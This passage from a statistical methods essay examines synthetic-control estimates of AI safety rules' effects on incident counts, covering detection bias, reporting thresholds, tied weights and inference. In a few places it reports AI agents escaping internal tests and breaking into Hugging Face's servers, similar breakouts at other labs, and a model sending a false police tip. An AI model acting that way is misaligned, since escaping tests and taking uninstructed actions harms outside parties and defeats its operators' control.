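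Researchers now use language models to label incidents because there are thousands of records. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts and eight models classified the same ten incidents. MIT measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two experts scored only 0.31 with each other on the severity of harm. Several models matched or beat that score when MIT compared them with the experts' agreed answers, but it is a low standard. On the risk tiers of the EU AI Act, half of the models initially did worse than chance. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level after MIT rewrote the instructions, though MIT had used the same ten incidents to revise them.

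Allmendinger and colleagues report better agreement of 0.92 between their main model and a human coder on 100 incidents. Two models agreed more closely on who had provided a system (0.86 to 0.92 across three runs) than on who had deployed it (0.66 to 0.84).

Random labelling errors mostly add noise. Classifying the months before a rule with one model and the months after with another would be worse, because the change of classifier could look like a change in safety. MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with its new model, which would avoid this problem. A rule may also make incidents easier to attribute to a developer. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends more reliable ways of tracing an AI agent to its source. If the treated developer adopted them, some incidents would move from the "unknown" half of the database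 into that developer's record.

### Numerator, denominator and detection

Mengesha and colleagues split a raw incident count into how much people use a system, how often it causes harm per use, and how likely that harm is to reach the record. In symbols, the expected number of recorded incidents for developer j in month t is

$$E[R_{jt}] = N_{jt}\, m_{jt}\, p_{jt},$$

where $N_{jt}$ is usage, $m_{jt}$ is the true incident rate and $p_{jt}$ is the share of incidents that someone records. Dividing the count by usage gives the recorded incident rate, with an expected value of $m_{jt}\,p_{jt}$. A researcher who wants the effect on m has to use data on the product.

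The choice of denominator can reverse a conclusion. In their case study, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that American users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 in which they sought support about suicide or self-harm, and 12 million in 2025. The chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of conversations that went badly therefore rose by two thirds, while the share fell from 60% to 33%.

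They reached these figures by applying OpenAI's published failure rates to every chatbot. That may be acceptable for estimating an industry trend, but a synthetic control built this way would be useless, because every developer would have the same failure rate by assumption.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on insurance, contains the most extensive attempt at a usage-adjusted incident index. Its incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits. Its usage index combines business spending with the numbers of users, messages and tokens (the chunks of text that models process). Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index grew to 3.8 times its starting value and the usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. When one series was left out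 at a time, incidents per unit of use in 2025 ranged from 11% to 31% of the 2023 level, so the fall looks real, but its size depends a lot on which series are included.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge several biases in their data. More public attention to AI brings more reports, while incidents that have become routine stop making news. The researchers suspect that this growing under-reporting is the larger effect. Companies that invest more in detection also find more violations, and their disclosures mix harms that happened with harms the company prevented, for example by banning accounts. Because the series has only three annual points, Trout and colleagues call the exercise descriptive.

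There is even less evidence for single developers. Trout and colleagues could make a comparison within only one company, OpenAI, whose moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while daily messages grew 5.8-fold. They had to decide whether to count the links OpenAI removed in bulk when it abolished a feature that let people make shared chats discoverable. These removals made up over 80% of the actions OpenAI took on its own initiative in 2024. Trout and colleagues excluded them, since they would otherwise have dominated the 2024 figures.

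Usage is also hard to compare between developers. The index uses monthly users for Google's Gemini and weekly users for ChatGPT. Counting tokens instead would not solve the problem, because reasoning models can use far more of them for the same question. If the treated developer moved its users to a model that needs five times as many tokens per answer, its incident rate per token would fall by 80% without any improvement in safety. Hours of use or completed tasks would be better measures if developers published those figures.

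### How a successful rule can look harmful

Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel when one compares two periods, if the method of measurement stays the same. Many safety rules are designed to change that method. SB 53 is meant to generate more evidence about AI risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others, so if it works as intended, people will learn of incidents they would previously have missed.

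Suppose a developer has 10 true incidents a month, of which 30% are recorded. It then adopts a rule that improves safety and also requires reporting. True incidents fall to 7, but the recorded share rises to 60%. Recorded incidents therefore rise from 3 to 4.2 a month, a 40% increase, even though the rule cut true incidents by 30%. Recorded incidents would have fallen only if the recorded share had stayed below about 43%.

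A synthetic control helps correct for a change in detection only if detection also changes at the donors. In the table below, the donors' true incidents stay at 10 a month and usage is constant everywhere.

| Recorded share after the rule | Treated developer | Synthetic control | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% everywhere | 3 → 2.1 | 3 → 3 | −0.9 (−30%) |
| 60% everywhere | 3 → 4.2 | 3 → 6 | −1.8 (−30%) |
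| 60% at the treated developer, 30% at the donors | 3 → 4.2 | 3 → 3 | +1.2 (+40%) |

When detection doubles for every developer, for instance because newspapers hire more AI reporters, the synthetic control doubles too. The estimated effect still has the right sign and percentage, but its size in incidents also doubles, so the percentage is safer to report. When detection changes only for the treated developer, the synthetic control doesn't reflect the change, so the estimated effect includes all of it. A perfect pre-treatment fit doesn't rule out this error, because the change in detection starts on the same day as the rule.

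Real changes in detection often fall somewhere between these cases. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that other firms then looked for similar incidents and found some previously undiscovered ones. Detection probably improved at every large laboratory that summer, but less at developers of open-weight models, who can't observe what happens on other people's computers. A well-matched mix of donors can account for a shared shock like this, but no choice of weights can remove the effect of a reporting duty that applies to only one developer.

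Taking logarithms would turn the product of m and p into a sum, which suits the factor model better. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, and small developers have many months with no incidents.

The bias can also make a rule look more effective than it is. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. If true incidents stay at 10 while the recorded share drops from 30% to 20%, recorded incidents fall from 3 to 2, and a rule that had no effect on incidents appears to have cut them by a third.

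### Reporting thresholds and confidential reports

Mandatory reports can miss incidents that newspapers cover. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, never became a mandatory report in California. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, an official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law covers a limited set of incidents that happen outside an evaluation, such as injuries, deaths and dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model. The intrusion involved OpenAI agents that had escaped from an internal test. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and none of them triggered the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

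According to an analysis by a California Assembly committee, amendments to the bill narrowed some incident categories to incidents that actually result in harm. California's official count can therefore stay at zero despite serious failures in those categories, as long as none of them causes harm. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, also said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. A count of zero could therefore mean either that nothing reportable happened or that nobody reported it.

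Reporting thresholds may soon change. OpenAI has asked California to make developers monitor for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information. GovAI wants mandatory reports to include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Federal agencies published voluntary guidance in October 2026 that defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected (Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Any of these changes could raise the reported total even if safety hadn't changed. A researcher can correct for this by applying one definition to the whole period, but only if somebody kept records of the events that used to fall below the threshold.

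Researchers may not get to see the incident reports. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated report every year, starting on January 1, 2027, but CalMatters (2025) notes that it won't identify the models involved. Researchers therefore can't use these annual reports to build a monthly series for each developer.

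Access to the original files would solve only part of the problem. The state has no mandatory reports from before 2026 and none from developers outside the law, so the files would cover neither the treated developers' earlier incidents nor the donors' incidents. Europe's reports would also be hard to use. According to GovAI, OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about Hugging Face, but Mengesha and colleagues say that reports under the AI Act go to different bodies, none of which has a mandate to combine or publish them.

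If the new reports stay secret, researchers gain a small advantage, because the reports can't directly inflate the public databases and a series built from news coverage keeps roughly the same source before and after the rule. Companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched with securities filings. But company disclosure matters much more for escapes from testing environments, and GovAI lists it among the main ways the public learned of the recent cases.

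The choice of date can also determine whether an incident falls before or after a safeguard. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. If Anthropic had adopted a new safeguard on September 1, the incident would count against the safeguard only if the researcher used one of the later dates. The date of the event is the right one, but it is often missing. Allmendinger and colleagues had it for 1,036 of their 1,901 incidents and used the date in the database for the other 865. Their results held with either date, but they compared incidents with periodic company filings, and a monthly series is more sensitive to dating errors.

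### Noise in small counts

Incident counts would vary randomly even if they were measured perfectly. If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With a mean of 3, the standard deviation is the square root of 3, or about 1.7. Roughly one month in 20 would have no incidents, and nearly one in five would have at least five, even if the developer's safety had not changed. The fall from 3 to 2.1 in the first row of the table is about half of one standard deviation, so it could not be detected from a single month's count.

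Under-reporting increases the noise relative to the mean. The 10 true incidents a month would have a standard deviation of 3.2, or 32% of the mean, while the 3 recorded incidents have a standard deviation of 1.7, or 58% of their mean.

Small donors are noisier still, because the outcome is a rate. A donor with the same recorded incident rate as the treated developer but a tenth of its usage averages 0.3 recorded incidents a month, so about three months in four have none. To compare the two developers, the researcher multiplies the donor's count by 10. The donor's series then jumps between 0 and 10 or more, with a standard deviation of 5.5, while the treated developer's hovers around 3.

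The Poisson figure is also usually a minimum, because AI incidents tend to cluster. One new trick for getting round safeguards can cause a dozen incidents in a week. The researcher also has to decide what counts as one incident. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and another Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. These could each count as one incident or many. The AI Incident Database treats an ongoing episode as one incident, which seems sensible.

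The alternative is to count every harm, but then a single entry can dominate the series. When Mengesha and colleagues did this for chatbots and self-harm, their count from the AI Incident Database went from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries caused nearly all the increase. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other described harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

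### Partial remedies

One option is to count only severe incidents, because a death or a large data breach is likely to become public with or without a reporting rule. Suppose one in ten of the developer's true incidents is severe, and the share of severe incidents that gets recorded rises only from 90% to 95%. If true severe incidents fall from 1 to 0.7 a month, recorded ones fall from 0.9 to about 0.67, so the estimated reduction is 26%, close to the true 30%. But the series then averages less than one incident a month, with a standard deviation larger than its mean. And because MIT's two experts agreed so little about severity, severe incidents should be defined by a plain fact, such as a death or a hospital admission, rather than by a score.

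Researchers can also use incidents that other people discover. Hugging Face detected and shut down an intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, KQED reported. Reuters later tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, according to Mission Local. A rule about OpenAI's internal reporting wouldn't change how well victims monitor their servers. But a victim may not know whose agent broke in. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the Hugging Face attack would have gone into the "unknown" half of the database, so the count still depends partly on what the developer discloses.

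Lawsuits come from outside the developer and always name a defendant. Trout and colleagues found 173 involving generative or frontier AI from 2023 to 2025, or about five a month for the whole industry. Many, such as newspapers' copyright claims, are not about safety incidents as a regulator would define them. The number of suits also depends on what lawyers think they can win.

A negative-control outcome is something the rule shouldn't affect but which is recorded in the same way. For a rule that restricts agents' access to the internet, it might be software faults that show one user's chats to another, provided the same team at the developer logs both. If recorded chat leaks double after the rule while the synthetic control for leaks stays flat, detection has probably doubled. Dividing the 4.2 recorded incidents by 2 gives 2.1, which is 30% below 3 and matches the true reduction. This only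 works if detection improved equally for both kinds of incident. If a law required reports of escaped agents but not of chat leaks, the negative control would stay flat and the researcher would wrongly conclude that detection hadn't changed.

Where no such outcome exists, the researcher can still show how much the estimated effect depends on detection. In the example, recorded incidents end up at 1.4 times the synthetic control. If the treated developer's detection improved by a factor of 1 to 3 relative to the donors', the true effect lies between a 40% increase and a 53% reduction in incidents. The researcher therefore can't tell whether the rule helped, and this range doesn't yet include sampling error.

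Narrowing it requires measuring detection directly. An auditor could run today's detection tools over the developer's stored logs from before and after the rule, so that the same kind of incident has the same chance of being found in both periods. The donors would have to allow the same search, and the old logs would have to exist. GovAI recommends that regulators specify which data frontier developers must preserve.

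## Fitting the weights and checking whether the data determine them

A researcher who has comparable incident rates for all developers still has to choose the weights, and the data may not determine them. Several mixes of donors may have tracked the treated developer equally well before the rule and then diverged after it. The fitting software returns only one of these mixes, and the estimated effect can depend on which one.

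### Why the weights stay between zero and one

The simplex constraint prevents extrapolation. Suppose the treated developer has 10 incidents per million hours of use, donor D has 6 and donor E has 3. Without the constraint, weights of 7/3 on D and −4/3 on E sum to one and reproduce the 10 exactly. If E's rate then rises from 3 to 6, this synthetic control falls from 10 to 6. A treated developer that stayed at 10 would appear to have got worse by 4 because E's rate rose. With nonnegative weights, a rise in a donor's rate cannot lower the synthetic control.

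The constraint also explains why few donors usually get weight. With two months of data, each developer is a point on a graph, and the possible mixes of three donors fill a triangle. If the treated developer is outside the triangle, the closest mix lies on a side or at a corner, so at most two donors get weight. The geometry is similar with more months and donors. In Abadie's West German example, only five of the 16 donor countries got weight, and Austria got 0.42.

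### When the treated developer is outside the donors' range

In the example above, the constraint puts all the weight on D, which leaves a gap of 4 before the rule. If no rate changes afterwards, the usual formula gives an effect of +4 even though the rule did nothing. Subtracting the earlier gap corrects this only if the gap would have stayed constant without the rule.

Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein (2018), in *The Augmented Synthetic Control Method*, estimate how much of the gap would have persisted. They fit a regression across the donors that predicts each one's later rate from its earlier rates. They then correct the synthetic control by the difference between the regression's predictions for the treated developer and for the mix:

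$$\hat{Y}^{\text{aug}}_{1t} = \sum_j \hat{w}_j Y_{jt} + \Big(\hat{m}_{1t} - \sum_j \hat{w}_j \hat{m}_{jt}\Big),$$

where $\hat{m}_{jt}$ is the prediction for developer j. Suppose that donors with one more incident before the rule tended to have 0.8 more after it. The correction is then 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so the synthetic control rises from 6 to 9.2 and the estimated effect shrinks from +4 to +0.8.

They recommend ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero. Their correction then amounts to choosing new weights that minimise

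$$\sum_{t=1}^{T_0}\Big(Y_{1t}-\sum_j w_jY_{jt}\Big)^2 + \rho\sum_j\left(w_j-\hat{w}_j\right)^2,$$

where the weights must still sum to one but may be negative. A large ρ keeps them close to the original weights, and a small ρ allows more extrapolation in return for a closer fit. If the original weights already fit perfectly, nothing changes.

The method may not help much with AI developers. Ben-Michael and colleagues warn that it can increase the error when the data are noisy, as monthly incident counts are. With five donors, the regression would also have only five data points, and it would have to predict the outcome for a developer unlike any of the donors.

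### Two perfect fits that may disagree

When the treated developer is inside the donors' range, the problem is instead that more than one mix of donors may fit perfectly. The post-rule columns in this invented example show two possible outcomes.

| Developer | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | After the rule, case 1 | After the rule, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
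| B | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Treated | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

Half A plus half B reproduces the treated developer's four months exactly, and so does C alone. Any mixture of these two solutions also fits. In case 1, all of them predict 6 after the rule and give an estimated effect of +1, so the effect is identified even though the weights aren't. In case 2, half A plus half B still predicts 6, but C predicts 9. The estimated effect is +1 with the first solution, −2 with the second, and anywhere in between with a mixture.

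The factor model explains the difference. Before the rule, all the rates share one factor, with values of 4, 4, 6 and 6. A second factor changes A's rate by −2, 0, 0 and +2, changes B's by the opposite amounts, and doesn't affect C or the treated developer. Any mix with equal weights on A and B cancels out the second factor. In case 1, these two factors fully account for the donors' rates after the rule. In case 2, something new, perhaps an attack on agents that browse the web, has raised C's rate by 3.

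If the treated developer is as exposed to this attack as C is, C is the right comparison and the rule prevented 2 incidents per million hours. If it isn't exposed, the right comparison is half A plus half B, and the rule raised the incident rate. The first four months contain no evidence about the developer's exposure, because the attack didn't exist yet. The researcher can look for evidence outside the data, for instance by checking whether the developer sells a browsing agent.

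In general, let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of weights that would still fit equally well with unlimited data from before the rule, and suppose that some of them are correct. The effect is point-identified if all of them give the same expected outcome after the rule:

$$\sum_j w_j\,E[\bar{Y}_j] = \sum_j w'_j\,E[\bar{Y}_j]\quad\text{for every } w, w' \text{ in } \mathcal{W},$$

where $\bar{Y}_j$ is donor j's average after the rule. This holds when every w in $\mathcal{W}$ matches the treated developer's sensitivity to each force that moves after the rule, $\sum_j w_j\mu_j=\mu_1$. If the predictions differ, the effect is only partially identified, as in case 2, where it lies between −2 and +1.

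### How often ties occur

When donors greatly outnumber months, several sets of weights normally fit equally well. *When a perfect pre-treatment fit means nothing*, a documentation page for the statistical software package mlsynth, explains why by counting equations. A perfect fit must satisfy one equation for each of the T₀ pre-treatment periods, plus one that makes the weights sum to one. If the number of donors, J, is larger than T₀ + 1 and the treated unit is inside the donors' range, infinitely many sets of weights will usually satisfy all these equations.

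The page reanalyses a 2026 study by Van Parys of campaign contributions to Kyrsten Sinema, one of two senators who held out against the Build Back Better Act. The study had nine months of data from before the treatment and 98 other senators from whom to build the synthetic control. Its published estimate was about 130,000 dollars in extra contributions over four months. Many different sets of weights fit the nine months perfectly, and their estimates range from 36,600 to 180,800 dollars. Sinema almost certainly received more than she otherwise would have, but the main analysis couldn't establish how much more.

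There are few AI developers, so a monthly series would usually have more months than donors. A study of hundreds of deployers, or one with only annual data, would have more donors than time periods, as with the senators. Ties can also occur with few donors, as they did with A, B and C. Two small developers with mostly empty months may have almost identical records, so weight can shift between them with hardly any change in the fit. If one of them launched a popular agent after the rule, the estimated effect would depend on how the weight was split between them.

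### Noise can bias the weights even in a long record

With real incident counts, the best mix will miss the treated developer's rate in most months. *Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Pre-Treatment Fit* (Ferman and Pinto, 2019) shows that the fitted weights are then generally wrong, even with unlimited data. This problem is different from ties because the data can determine a single set of weights that is incorrect.

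Take one shared force with variance ω, and temporary shocks with variance σ² at every developer. Over a long record, the average squared miss approaches

$$\omega\Big(\mu_1-\sum_j w_j\mu_j\Big)^2+\sigma^2\Big(1+\sum_j w_j^2\Big).$$

The first term is zero when the mix has the right sensitivity to the shared force. The second is smallest when all donors have equal weights, because their temporary shocks then average out best. Minimising the sum means accepting a somewhat worse match to reduce the noise.

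Suppose donor F has a sensitivity of 1, like the treated developer, and donor G has a sensitivity of 0. The correct weight on F is 1, but if ω equals σ², the sum is smallest when F's weight is 2/3. When the shared force later adds 3 incidents at F and at the treated developer, the synthetic control rises by only 2, and a rule with no effect appears to have caused one extra incident. T₀ doesn't appear in the formula, so a longer record brings the estimated weight closer to 2/3 rather than to 1. With less noise, so that ω is nine times σ², the weight on F rises to about 0.91 and the false effect falls to about 0.27 incidents.

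The errors average out if, once the rule is in place, the shared force is above its earlier average as often as below it. That is unlikely for an AI safety law, because legislators tend to act when a new kind of harm is growing, and that harm will probably keep growing for a while after the law takes effect.

Ferman and Pinto measured the bias on artificial data modelled on monthly employment in American states. A correct set of weights always existed and the treatment had no effect, but one shared force jumped when the treatment began. When the treated state was the second most sensitive to that force, the synthetic control had about half the bias of difference-in-differences after ten years of data, and about a third with the longest record they tried. The bias was closer to zero for states with mid-range sensitivity.

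The largest biases occurred when the weights were concentrated on a few donors, so Ferman and Pinto recommend reporting the norm of the weights, $\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$. It equals 1 when one donor has all the weight and $1/\sqrt{J}$ when all J donors share it equally. For the synthetic California it is about 0.49. They cite a result by Ferman that the bias can vanish as the weights spread across more donors and the norm approaches zero. With six AI developers as donors, the norm can't go below 0.41, so a study of AI rules can't rely on that result.

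### Why a perfect fit can prove little

A close fit protects against this bias only if the record is long. With a single month of data, any developer whose rate lies between those of two donors gets a perfect fit, even if the three have nothing in common. Matching the random shocks too is called overfitting, and it takes more donors when there are more months. Ferman and Pinto note that the bias they identify remains when a perfect fit comes from overfitting, and they advise keeping J small relative to T₀.

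In *Double and Single Descent in Causal Inference*, Spiess, Imbens and Venugopal (2023) reach a more favourable conclusion about large donor pools. They fitted synthetic Californias to cigarette sales from 1984 to 1986 and predicted sales in 1987 and 1988, before the tobacco law. They used between one and 20 donor states and, for each number of states, averaged the prediction error over every possible combination. The average error fell steadily as they added states, even after some of the synthetic Californias matched the 1984 to 1986 sales exactly.

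They explain this with a property of the simplex constraint. The weights from a full donor pool are always a weighted average of the weights from the pools with one donor removed. Adding a donor therefore works like averaging several forecasts, and the average usually has a smaller error than a typical individual forecast.

The two positions are compatible. Spiess and colleagues compare a large pool with a smaller one chosen at random, and they agree that knowing which donors are suitable can improve the result. They also break ties with a fixed rule. Their experiment is evidence that extra donors can improve predictions on average, but it doesn't show that a perfect fit makes a particular prediction reliable. It also uses annual cigarette sales, which are far steadier than monthly AI incidents.

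### Rules for choosing among the fits

Spiess and colleagues break ties by choosing the solution with the smallest norm. An L2 penalty adds $\rho\sum_j w_j^2$ to the sum of squared misses, and its solution approaches this one as ρ shrinks to zero. In case 2, the rule gives A, B and C a weight of one third each. The prediction is then 7, the treated developer's actual rate, so the estimated effect is zero.

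Abadie and L’Hour (2021), in *A Penalized Synthetic Control Estimator for Disaggregated Data*, penalise donors that differ from the treated unit individually. Applied to past outcomes, their method minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T_0}\Big(Y_{1t}-\sum_j w_jY_{jt}\Big)^2+\rho\sum_j w_j\sum_{t=1}^{T_0}\left(Y_{1t}-Y_{jt}\right)^2.$$

C's record is identical to the treated developer's, so C receives all the weight and the estimated effect in case 2 is −2. This penalty exists because an average of very different donors can be misleading when outcomes depend nonlinearly on their characteristics. For example, a developer with a moderate number of agents may not behave like the average of one with none and one with thousands.

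This penalty usually makes the weights unique, but *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design* (2021) notes that uniqueness requires a condition on how the donors' characteristics are arranged. Two small developers with no recorded incidents in any month would violate this condition, because the penalty treats them identically. The L2 penalty would instead split the weight equally between them.

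Liao, Shi and Zheng (2025), in *A Relaxation Approach to Synthetic Control*, stop looking for the closest fit. They accept any weights that satisfy

$$\Big|\frac{1}{T_0}\sum_{t=1}^{T_0}Y_{jt}\Big(Y_{1t}-\sum_k w_kY_{kt}\Big)\Big|\le\kappa\quad\text{for every donor } j,$$

and choose the set with the smallest norm. The condition limits how strongly the remaining gap can be related to any one donor's rate. They designed the method for donors that fall into hidden groups with the same sensitivities, for example chatbot companies and coding-tool companies. Within a group the best choice is equal weights, which average out as much noise as possible, and the method approaches them without knowing who belongs to which group.

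Their simulations compare all these methods. The last column below gives the prediction error with 40 donors, 30 periods before treatment and no groups.

| Method | Weights on A, B and C | Estimated effect in case 2 | Error in Liao and colleagues' simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard synthetic control | Any of the perfect fits | −2 to +1 | 0.548 |
| L2 penalty | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0.491 |
| Abadie and L’Hour's penalty | 0, 0, 1 | −2 | 0.775 |
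| Augmented synthetic control | Same as the standard method | −2 to +1 | 0.581 |
| Relaxation | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0.452 |

Across all the simulations without groups, the error from relaxation was a median of 27% lower than the error from the standard method. This measure somewhat favours relaxation, because Liao and colleagues compare each prediction with that of the most evenly spread correct weights, which relaxation is designed to find. When they put the treated unit outside the donors' range and compared predictions with its actual untreated outcomes, the reduction was only 2% to 3%, partly because no method can predict the random noise in those outcomes. All their simulations used at least 40 donors, far more than any study of frontier developers would have.

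For noisy incident counts, an L2 penalty seems a reasonable default. But a penalty only makes the weights unique. It adds no information about whether the new attack in case 2 affects the treated developer. Agreement between several rules for choosing the weights isn't strong evidence either. In the Senate example, four ways of choosing among the near-perfect fits gave estimates between $113,700 and $130,500, a small part of the range the data allowed.

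The researcher should choose the rule for choosing the weights before looking at post-treatment outcomes. Abadie notes that the weights depend only on pre-treatment data, so a researcher can calculate them before the later outcomes exist. For a law with a known start date, that means publishing the weights before the law takes effect.

### Checks on the fitted weights

A simple check is to refit the synthetic control without each donor in turn. In case 2, the estimate is +1 without C but −2 without A or without B, which shows the ambiguity. The fit matters as well as the estimate, because if removing a donor makes the fit much worse, a change in the estimate may only mean that the donor was essential.

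A researcher can test for overfitting by holding out some of the months before the rule. With the 34 months of ChatGPT data from before the governor signed SB 53, they could fit the weights on the first 24 and predict the last 10. The average gap in those 10 months should be close to zero, and Abadie suggests a similar exercise for judging the size and direction of any bias. The test can't detect a small bias, because if a developer averages 3 incidents a month, its ten-month average has a standard deviation of about 0.55 from chance alone.

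Holding out months also fails to expose the problem in case 2. Weights fitted to the first three months predict the fourth perfectly, whichever tied solution the researcher uses, because the attack that makes the solutions' predictions differ came later.

A shared trend can make a poor match look good. If incidents are growing at every developer, almost any mix of developers will follow the rise. Ferman and Pinto recommend removing such trends before judging the fit. When they subtracted the average of the comparison regions from the Basque data in each year, the fit was less impressive but still reasonably good. They concluded that bias probably didn't explain much of the estimated cost of terrorism, because that cost was large compared with the earlier gaps. The same argument would not work for an AI safety rule with a modest effect.

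Finally, the researcher can report the range of estimates over all weights that fit almost as well as the best ones. Write Q(w) for the average squared miss before the rule and $\hat{\tau}(w)$ for the estimated effect with weights w. The range runs from the smallest to the largest $\hat{\tau}(w)$ among weights that meet the simplex constraint and satisfy

$$Q(w)\le Q(\hat{w})+\kappa.$$

Setting κ to zero is too strict. Suppose C had 4.2 incidents in the first month instead of 4. Half A plus half B would then be the only perfect fit, and the estimate in case 2 would be +1 with no ties. But C alone would miss by only 0.2 incidents in one month out of four and would still give −2. Chance variation in monthly counts is many times larger than that, so a sensible κ would keep both sets of weights. Here κ is a matter of judgement, but formal bounds over all plausible weights require deriving it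 from the noise in the data.

Dropping dissimilar donors can narrow the range of estimates. Van Parys repeated his analysis with smaller pools, a check that mlsynth credits to *Synthetic Controls in Action* (Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida, 2022). With the top 70 senators, estimates from weights that fit perfectly ran from 128,600 to 135,300 dollars, close to his published figure. With the top 90, they ran from 59,800 to 180,800 dollars. A researcher with five AI developers can do little of this, because dropping two or three would leave very few to compare against.

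## Why ordinary standard errors and the bootstrap fail

Refitting without each donor in turn, or reporting the range of estimates from nearly equally good fits, shows how much an estimate depends on the weights, but neither produces an interval with known coverage. Such an interval is usually calculated as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error estimates how much the result would vary if the study were repeated. For example, an estimated effect of −2 incidents with a standard error of 0.5 gives an interval from about −3 to −1.

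This recipe assumes that the estimate's errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and that the standard error accurately measures their spread. Both assumptions are usually reasonable for a plain average of many months, because averages of many weakly related shocks are close to normal (the central limit theorem). A synthetic control estimate also depends on fitted weights, whose errors can behave quite differently from those of a plain average.

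### Noise after the rule and error in the weights

Li (2017), in *Statistical Inference for Average Treatment Effects Estimated by Synthetic Control Methods*, separates the two kinds of error. Suppose that some weights w are correct, so that the treated developer's rate without the rule equals the weighted average of the donors plus a shock that averages zero. Then

$$\hat{\tau}-\tau=\frac{1}{T_1}\sum_{t=T_0+1}^{T_0+T_1}v_t\;-\;\sum_{j=2}^{J+1}\left(\hat{w}_j-w_j\right)\bar{Y}_j,$$

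where $v_t$ combines the shock in month t with any difference between that month's effect and the average effect, and $\bar{Y}_j$ is donor j's average rate after the rule. The sum over months is ordinary noise, to which the central limit theorem applies. The sum over donors is the error from the weights. Since both sets of weights sum to one, only differences between donors matter, and wrong weights would do no harm if every donor had the same rate after the rule.

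With few donors, the noise shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T_1}$ and the weight error in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T_0}$, so their relative size depends on $\sqrt{T_1/T_0}$. For SB 53, dated from the governor's signature, an ideal ChatGPT record would have 34 months before and 14 months after by the end of November 2026. The ratio would then be $\sqrt{14/34} \approx 0.64$, which makes the weight error too large to ignore. Even at a ratio of 0.47, in Li's simulations with 90 periods before treatment and 20 after, a test that leaves out the weight error rejected a true null hypothesis 17% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

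### When a donor's true weight is zero

If there are two donors, A and B, and the correct weight on A is 0, then without the simplex constraint the estimated weight on A would be normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.2. Half of the estimates would be negative. The constraint sets these to 0 and leaves the positive ones unchanged, so the constrained estimate is 0 half the time and averages 0.16 the other half, which gives an overall mean of 0.08.

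If A has 5 more incidents per million hours than B after the rule, the synthetic control is too high by 0.4 on average, so a useless rule appears to prevent 0.4 incidents. The errors are also skewed, since the weights cause no error half the time but make the rule look better by more than 1.6 incidents one time in 20. Quadrupling the pre-treatment record halves both these numbers and the standard deviation, so the bias stays equally large relative to the spread.

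The usual interval contains the true effect too rarely even when the standard deviation is correct. Suppose the noise after the rule has a standard deviation of 0.5. Including the weight error raises the standard deviation of the total error to 0.77, which gives an interval of plus or minus 1.5. That interval contains the true effect 91% of the time instead of 95%, and nearly all the misses make the rule look better than it is. (If A had the lower rate, they would make it look worse.) Ignoring the weight error would give an interval of plus or minus 1, which contains the true effect only about 78% of the time.

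Andrews (1999), in *Estimation When a Parameter is on a Boundary*, worked out the general theory for cases where the true value lies on the edge of what the constraints allow. In large samples, the estimator then typically behaves like a function of a normal variable rather than a normal variable itself. The theory allows the boundary to have kinks, as the simplex's does at its edges and corners.

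Li applies this approach to synthetic controls. She derives the limiting distribution of the weights by projecting the normal errors of an unconstrained regression onto the directions that stay inside the constraints. With several donors, setting a negative weight to zero can also change the best weights on the other donors. In one of her examples, which requires nonnegative weights but doesn't make them sum to one, the unconstrained weights on two correlated donors are 1 and −1, and the constrained weights are 0.5 and 0.

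If every true weight is positive, the constraints stop mattering once the record is long enough, and the normal approximation works again. But it seems unlikely that every true weight is positive when the method gives most donors zero weight, as synthetic California did with 33 of its 38 donor states. A fitted weight of zero doesn't prove that the true weight is zero, but a small positive true weight causes almost the same problem. If the true weight on A were 0.05, with the same standard deviation of 0.2, the estimated weight would still be exactly 0 about 40% of the time, and the average error in the effect would be 0.29 incidents.

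### Why resampling the months doesn't repair it

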